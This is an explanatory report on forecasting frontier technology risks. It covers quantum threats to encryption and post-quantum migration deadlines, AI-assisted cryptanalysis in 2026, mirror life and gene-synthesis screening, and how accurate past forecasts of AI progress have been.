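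The 71% is very uncertain because there were so few important technologies, and Simpson and colleagues put the plausible range at 36% to 92%. Many false alarms may be acceptable if checking each one takes little effort and missing an important technology would do serious harm. Some of the alarms may not have been false, because the service existed partly to help control how hospitals adopt new technology. If a warning led hospitals to hold back, the technology would have had less impact and the warning would have looked wrong.

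A similar test would be possible for bioengineering. Kemp and colleagues published the participants' scores for the issues they rejected as well as the 20 they chose, so a reviewer could check in 2030 whether the chosen issues had mattered more than the other sixty or so. The test would still miss any issues that none of the 38 participants suggested.

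## When might quantum computing and biotechnology change the risks?

A quantum computer that could break much of today's encryption may well arrive within ten years, though few specialists expect one within five. Biotechnology has no single comparable milestone, and its specialists worry about several dangers that could arise at very different times.

### How a quantum computer would break a public key

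Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key encryption. Anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than starting with 3,233 and finding those two factors. In an RSA-2048 key, the product has about 617 digits, and no known method would let a conventional computer factor it in a useful amount of time.

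Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, finds a number's factors by looking for a repeating pattern. For 15, the pattern can come from the remainders left when the powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

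For an RSA-2048 key, the pattern is far too long for a conventional computer to follow. A quantum computer can process many powers together in a "superposition" and then make the wrong pattern lengths largely cancel out, which reveals the right one. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. Ciphers in which both sides share one secret key are much safer, because the best known general quantum attack only halves the key's effective length, and users can compensate by choosing a longer key.

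Spies or criminals can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The World Economic Forum therefore calls the threat to private data immediate. The threat to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, comes later, because attackers can't forge them until such a computer exists.

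*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives a rule for deciding when to act. Some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years needed to replace the encryption, exceeds the number of years until a quantum computer can break that encryption. For example, a hospital might have to protect records for 15 years and need five years to change its systems, with a quantum computer able to break the old encryption in 12. A record sent on the last day of the old system must stay secret until year 20, eight years after the encryption can be broken. Even a record sent today would be exposed for three years if someone has copied it.

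### The newest survey and the 53% error

Mosca and Piani have asked quantum computing specialists every year since 2019 how likely it is that someone will build a machine able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Their latest report, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, puts the average chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. The table compares the ten-year answers with those of the previous survey. Some of the newer counts come from PostQuantum's review of the survey, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026).

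| Ten-year forecast | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 32 | 26 |
| Average chance | 19–34% | 28–49% |
| Experts who chose more than 5% | 17 (53%) | 19 (73%) |
| Experts who chose "about 50%" or more | 10 (31%) | 13 (50%) |
| Experts who chose more than 70% | 5 (16%) | 6 (23%) |

In its 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum misreports the 2024 survey as finding that 53% of experts see at least a 50% chance of such a machine within a decade. In the survey, 53% put the chance above 5%, and only 31% chose about 50% or more. Even that 31% could include experts who put the chance as low as 30%, because the answer "about 50%" covers everything from 30% to 70%. The Forum's claim happens to be nearly right for the newer survey, in which half the experts chose that answer or a higher one.

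The width of the answer bands also explains why the average is a range. An expert who chooses "about 50%" counts as 30% in the low average and 70% in the high one. The range of 28–49% therefore doesn't measure how much the experts disagree. They disagree a great deal. In 2024 one respondent put the odds of such a machine within ten years at "near-zero", while two others put them above 95%.

PostQuantum argues that with so few respondents and such wide bands, two or three changed answers could shift the averages noticeably. Such a shift would still be too small to explain the latest rise. Moving one of the 26 experts from the band below into the "about 50%" band adds only 1.5 percentage points to the high average, which rose by 15. A different mix of respondents might explain more of the rise. None of the 26 was based in China, for instance, although the respondents considered it the country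 most likely to challenge North America's lead.

The surveys also don't show the date coming steadily closer. Those from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a machine by the mid-2030s than the newest one does, and forecasts fell in 2022 and 2023 before recovering. Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. That commercial interest is a reason to look at the experts' answers rather than the urgent language around them, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

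### Smaller machines on paper

Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so engineers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million qubits, partly by allowing the calculation to take up to a week. The Pinnacle Architecture, a design published after the latest survey closed, would need fewer than 100,000 under what PostQuantum calls aggressive assumptions.

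The estimate has therefore fallen about 200-fold in seven years, although nobody has built any of these machines. Google's Willow chip, which the surveyed experts considered a major advance, has 105 physical qubits. It is important because of its error correction. A logical qubit on the chip lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one, which suggests that adding qubits can make a machine more reliable. However, a useful attack would need many logical qubits to work together for hours or days. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University, thinks the remaining obstacles are mainly engineering problems and expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

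The survey question may also be too narrow. A machine that took a week to break a key would fail its 24-hour test, but an intelligence agency would wait a week for an important key. Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the field has concentrated on the wrong target, because elliptic-curve keys should fall well before RSA-2048. PostQuantum estimates that breaking them would take roughly half as many physical qubits. Secret research could shorten the timetable further. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about it thought it could make a difference of two years or more.

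### The deadlines for new encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Governments have begun to set dates for switching to it.

| Authority | Early steps | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's federal government | Departmental plans by April 2026 | End of 2031 | 2035 |
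| European Union | Start in 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Find what needs replacing by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| US standards agency NIST (2024 draft) | – | Discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 | Disallow it after 2035 |

Canada's dates are binding on its own departments, while the UK's are guidance. Both are too late for some secrets. If a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives in 2035, an organisation that meets a 2031 deadline will have protected its new messages in time, but anyone who copied its sensitive data before the switch will be able to read it.

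Browser traffic has moved further towards quantum-safe encryption than most organisations' own systems have. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, one of the new standards. Few organisations have made all their own systems quantum-safe, and the World Economic Forum cites an IBM index that gives the average one 25 out of 100 for readiness. A few browser makers and network companies can switch millions of users with a software update, but a hospital or power company has to find every old device and program that uses encryption, and some of the suppliers may no longer exist.

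### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Cryptographers have usually treated quantum computers as the main long-term threat to public-key cryptography. In 2026, AI running only on conventional computers found weaknesses in cryptographic designs.

The most important result concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its developers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional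 guidance.

The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users had to change their keys.

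Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The attack works on seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type. It is still impossible in practice because the attacker would need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) considers the two results very different in quality, and the HAWK attack is much easier to check because anyone can run it. Anthropic's model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

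The RSA results attracted more attention but matter less. In September the engineer Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the slightly larger RSA-896 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Claude helped coordinate the computing but did not discover a new algorithm (Newsroom America, 2026, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*).

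Both numbers are much smaller than the ones in modern keys. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculates that RSA-260, which has 862 bits, is about as hard to break as a 74-bit shared key. The usual figure for RSA-2048 is 112 bits, which is 38 bits more and means about 275 billion times as much work. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits, so the record has grown by about ten bits a year and would take more than a century to reach 2,048 at that pace. A better algorithm could suddenly make this extrapolation worthless, but the September records did not involve one.

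Rumours of such an algorithm spread in November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he trusted reports of important unpublished results at AI laboratories, though he had not seen the work. By 29 November no laboratory had published a new factoring method or broken an RSA key of the size people use, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). Anthropic published four papers the next day. None was about RSA, but one describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace RSA.

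An outside panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", meaning that it is faster in theory but would take far too much computation to carry out. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether they can make it practical. The other three papers support the security of this family of encryption, which relies on problems about regular grids of points called lattices.

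These results don't make it more urgent to replace properly generated RSA-2048 or AES keys than the quantum timetable already does, but they are a reason not to rely on a single replacement. The panel advises organisations to keep migrating, choose the highest security level their systems support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. Switching to lattice-based encryption would help if AI discovered a fast way to factor numbers, and combining schemes would help if it discovered a fast way to attack lattices. It also helps to find weaknesses before deployment, as happened with HAWK.

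### Biotechnology and the warning about mirror life

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2025 has a chapter on the possible loss of control over biotechnology. It weighs new treatments, including gene therapies, against the dangers of deliberate misuse, accidents and weak ethical rules, and warns that AI is speeding up the field. The chapter is more useful as a list of concerns than as a timetable, because biologists have no agreed test for when their field becomes dangerous. Quantum specialists, by contrast, can debate when a machine will factor a particular number. Some biological dangers, such as accidents with natural pathogens, do not depend on new technology.

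Mirror life is the clearest example of a danger that scientists identified early. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such an organism, and that natural predators might not control it. It could then spread widely and cause many deadly infections.

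The 38 scientists judged that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. That puts the earliest plausible date around 2034, near the end of the period the Forum's ten-year survey covers. AI might help with the design, but perhaps much less with the laboratory work.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support efforts to create them. The case for stopping early is unusually good because the benefits of mirror organisms seem modest. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs, without making a mirror cell. The main objection is that the danger remains theoretical and that badly drawn rules could obstruct this harmless chemistry. That is a fair reason to define the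 limits carefully, but not to wait until someone has nearly succeeded. Several of the scientists who signed the warning had earlier been interested in making mirror cells themselves, so they are harder to dismiss as outsiders who dislike the research.

### Gene synthesis and AI-designed biology

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies, many of which check both the sequence and the customer to avoid supplying material for a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This screening is one of the few points where a modest rule could stop many kinds of misuse, but only if customers who are refused cannot get the same order filled by a less careful company.

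The rules on screening orders are still incomplete. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed legal screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance for companies in 2024.

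AI makes screening harder because companies have traditionally looked for similarity to known threats, and AI can design proteins that look unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested commonly used screening software on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and it missed some of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on an update, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study showed that screening software needs regular updates, but it took place entirely on computers, so it did not show that the missed proteins would have been harmful.

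AI can now design complete viral genomes as well as single proteins. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that 16 of about 300 AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. But they are very simple, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI could design a human pathogen, but better evidence that policies written for copies of known organisms will need to cover new designs. The Forecasting Research Institute has separately surveyed specialists on whether AI could design a human pathogen.

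### Why survey respondents worry less than specialists

The World Economic Forum's respondents rate quantum computing and biotechnology together, as part of "frontier technologies". In the 2026 edition, that category ranked last of 33 risks over the next two years and 25th over the next ten.

The two-year rank is quite consistent with specialists' views. In 2024, 18 of the 32 quantum experts saw less than a 1% chance of a code-breaking machine within five years, and the scientists who warned about mirror life expected that creating it would take at least a decade of difficult work. Someone who shared all their fears could therefore still rate the damage before 2028 as low.

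Over ten years, part of the gap may come from overlapping categories, as with AI. The World Economic Forum counts the release of man-made pathogens under infectious diseases, and accidents at biological laboratories under biological, chemical or nuclear hazards. A quantum attack on a bank could count as cyber insecurity, which ranks much higher. The Forum also reports that respondents see cyber insecurity as the leading consequence of frontier technologies, so they may be recording their worries about quantum attacks under that category.

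Respondents could also be right that the damage will be limited. A machine that needs a day to break each key could break at most 365 a year. Its owner would probably use it on military or diplomatic secrets rather than everyone's email, and most important systems might have new encryption by then. In biology, designing a pathogen on a computer is much easier than making one that works and spreads, and nobody is known to have caused mass deaths with an engineered one.

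Specialists reply that a few keys can matter enormously. If an attacker broke the key that a software company uses to sign its updates, millions of computers might accept malicious code as genuine. Similarly, a pathogen that spreads from person to person can cause widespread harm after a single escape. Many specialists earn their living from the problem they describe, or entered the field because it already worried them, so their concern is not neutral evidence. But they are more likely than a general business leader to notice that an estimate has fallen from 20 million qubits to under a million.

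The Forum's ranking is a poor guide to when preparation should begin, however much damage these technologies eventually cause. A respondent can reasonably rank frontier technologies 25th among ten-year risks and still want a hospital to start replacing its encryption now, because the replacement takes years and cannot protect records that someone has already copied.

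## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Many have overestimated how fast other technologies would advance and how soon AI would replace workers or alarm the public. Nearly all the forecasts with known results looked one to three years ahead, so they are a better guide to 2028 than to 2036.

### What the XPT forecasters expected of AI

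The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of either superforecasters or domain experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and forecasting. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

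By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
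| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but the experts' forecasts were closer. The four results are not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. Counting them as a single result gives odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' forecasts would give about 65 to 1. Even odds of 3 to 1 are a reason to trust the experts more on this subject.

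The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

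On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The fact that AI advanced sooner than expected therefore doesn't justify moving every ten-year technology forecast earlier. Forecasts for anything that needs new factories, such as large quantum computers, could just as easily be too optimistic.

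### People against trend lines

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple forecasting rules do well on such questions. The group median was far more accurate than the typical individual, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it was also more accurate than simply predicting no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

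For a ten-year forecast, this suggests starting from the trend and departing from it only for a good reason. It also suggests giving a panel's median more weight than one famous forecaster's opinion. But someone still has to choose which trend to use. Over five years, METR's time horizons would grow about 380-fold at the old doubling time of seven months and about 100,000-fold at the newest one of 3.6 months. Both figures are extrapolations, and the XPT results provide no basis for choosing between them.

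### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

Short-term accuracy did not show whose views on long-term risk deserve the most trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one probably would have shown up.

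People already use the tournament's long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that they are not necessarily correct. They may be the best forecasts available, but a good record on questions about 2024 is little reason to believe a forecast for 2100, especially when the superforecasters and experts disagree so much about that date.

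More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, since both groups thought it unlikely. It could therefore take many years without a catastrophe, or without AGI, to show that the lower forecasts were right.

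### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year in a survey that AI Digest ran and Epoch AI published. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were unusually confident about AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

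| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, with human experts at 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
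| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, except for Cybench. The starting figures make them look a little better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and almost 72% on SWE-Bench Verified, and the organisers added these scores while the survey was running. Even so, forecasting 40% on FrontierMath was impressive.

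The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but respondents were furthest off in doubting that AI would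 give much help to non-experts trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A forecaster could therefore predict the test scores almost perfectly and still be wrong about money, danger and politics, which matter more over ten years. As in the XPT, people's accuracy was unrelated to their views of the future. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster gains on the tests but were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

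### Eighteen months of forecasts, by group

Todd's October 2026 review covers more kinds of forecaster. The table gives one of his examples for each group except company leaders, for whom it gives his rule of thumb.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 | 2026 |
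| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI company leaders | Events they expected within six months | Took roughly 6 to 18 months |

Todd's forecast was higher than most on the LEAP panel but lower than the one AI Digest's respondents had made months earlier, even though theirs was for a date a year sooner. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On a steady exponential curve, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%, but after a two-point gain people tend to expect another two points.

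Not everything has moved faster than expected. Todd finds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the tasks AI should complete with 80% success under the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes at that rate inside OpenAI and Google. Both assessments can be right, since a company may earn a great deal from AI that still needs frequent help. But they show how much a forecaster's grade depends on who chooses the questions, and Todd chose the questions for his assessment after arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

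### The LEAP forecasts that can be scored

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the Lean community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, using a language that lets a computer check every step. AI may have met the forecast's condition earlier, in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

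By the Brier score, 60% was a fairly good forecast. It scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The forecast of the timing was much worse. If the experts thought a solution had the same chance each year until one was found, their 60% by 2040 implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The panel's forecast of time horizons is harder to score. Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The record had already passed 3 hours by early May.

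According to Faisal, METR's November update puts the best systems' time horizon at about a working week. This is presumably the 50% horizon, which METR usually quotes first. In the spring, the longest 50% horizon was about 17 hours, five and a half times the 80% figure. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours, twice what the experts and superforecasters expected.

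This conversion is rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in the human completion times tend to lower measured 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raise 50% horizons, so the ratio between the two partly reflects the method. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Some of the gap comes from an outdated starting point, as with AI Digest's revenue question. LEAP told panelists that the record was 1.5 hours, but 18 days after the survey opened, METR published one twice as long. The record rose from about 3 hours in the spring to 7 in November, which is little more than one doubling and close to the pace the experts had expected. METR normally needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some entirely, so forecasters who start from its latest published number will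 often start too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the AI Digest survey, also underestimated time horizons. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The plausible range for that model was 5 to 66 hours, so the result was weaker evidence than the 12-hour estimate alone would imply. A year-end horizon of 40 hours would still be within her range, though near the top, and even a good forecaster should expect one outcome in five to exceed their 80th percentile.

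### Why early scoring makes forecasters look slow

An event forecast for 2030 can turn out to be early at any time before then, but nobody can know that it is late until 2031. Suppose a panel forecasts 100 events for 2030, and half happen early and half happen late. A check in 2026 will find some events that happened early and none that were late.

This affects the Millennium Prize result and LEAP's forecast that AI would score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, a score a model reached within weeks. Both were real misses, but they are weak evidence of how many of the panel's other forecasts will turn out too early. Forecasts for a fixed date that has now passed are better evidence. These include the AI Digest survey, the XPT's mathematics questions and LEAP's forecast that AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. They still show more underestimation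 than overestimation of AI, but the imbalance is smaller than the most dramatic examples suggest.

### A survey that looked right in 2023

The best evidence that AI researchers can forecast their own field comes from a 2016 survey in which 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Seven years later, Scott Alexander checked the results in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, and judged the researchers "just right" overall. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later. Only one result fell outside their 90% range, which was AI's continued failure to beat the best human players of *Angry Birds*.

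The same article contains strong evidence against trusting such surveys. When the organisers repeated the questions with a new group of researchers in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than expected, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came later. Some had been met before the survey. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them had ranged from four to ten years.

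Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years. The 2016 result may therefore have been partly luck.

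Forecasts for mathematics were also too late. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and researchers in 2022 expected it in 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

It is similarly unclear whether people forecasting AGI are responding to evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, but leaves open whether this reflects real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone cannot explain the change, because the median date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 24 years away in the 2023 survey. But 24 years does fall within the habitual range.

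AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects, so a good general record doesn't guarantee accuracy on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on the AI questions too, but by about 30% less. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts on four platforms. The study found that events happened about as often as their forecast probabilities implied, but it also found consistent errors in some of the most consequential areas.

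### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known predictions about AI have failed because their dates were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions and had graded five by August. Only the prediction of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

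The tracker focuses on the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The one correct prediction was about a mathematics contest with a clear score, while at least two of the misses were about workplaces. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Participants had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

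Revenue is an exception to the pattern of people underestimating what AI can do and overestimating how fast the world will use it. Even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did in 2025. Customers can evidently start paying for AI long before it replaces workers such as radiologists.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can also err by being too sure. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many of the questions asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. If readers judge their own certainty well, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the answer.

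Carlini (2025) surveyed readers and showed, before the outcomes were known, that many of their forecasts would be wrong. For one question, readers gave a range for the share of human competitors that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Their ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Some readers expected AI to stay below the average competitor and others expected it to beat nearly everyone, and both groups were too confident. Overconfidence appeared throughout the survey, among both readers who expected AGI soon and those who thought AI was a fad.

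The respondents were volunteers, many of whom may have had little practice at giving ranges, so the result does not show that professional forecasters are equally overconfident. But the researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave ranges that were too narrow, and eight milestones fell outside their 90% ranges within months. Moving every date earlier would not have helped people whose ranges were too narrow and too optimistic.

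### How far should forecasts move?

The record justifies moving some forecasts of AI capabilities earlier. The size of the shift depends on who made them and what they measure.

A reasonable rough correction to a typical expert panel's AI forecasts is to assume progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the panel expects. In the AI Digest survey, the median revenue forecast implied 2.5-fold growth from the correct starting point, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, which is 1.7 times the expected pace on a logarithmic scale. Time horizons have grown at between one and two times the expected pace, depending on the starting figure. AI Digest's respondents were about right on most tests, but nearly all forecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

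LEAP's forecasts put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at 20%. If the chance rises steadily, it will be about 15% by the end of 2036. If progress runs 1.5 times as fast as the panel assumed, the next ten years will bring 15 years' worth of progress, and the chance by the end of 2036 rises to the one the panel gave for 2041, about 24%. At twice the assumed pace it rises to 33%, and at three times to 48%.

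There are good reasons to stay near the lower end. The panel answered in spring 2026 and already knew about the surprises of 2025, so correcting for them would count them twice. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires skill in every non-physical occupation, whereas AI has progressed fastest where a computer can check the answer. The recent pace may not last, either. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

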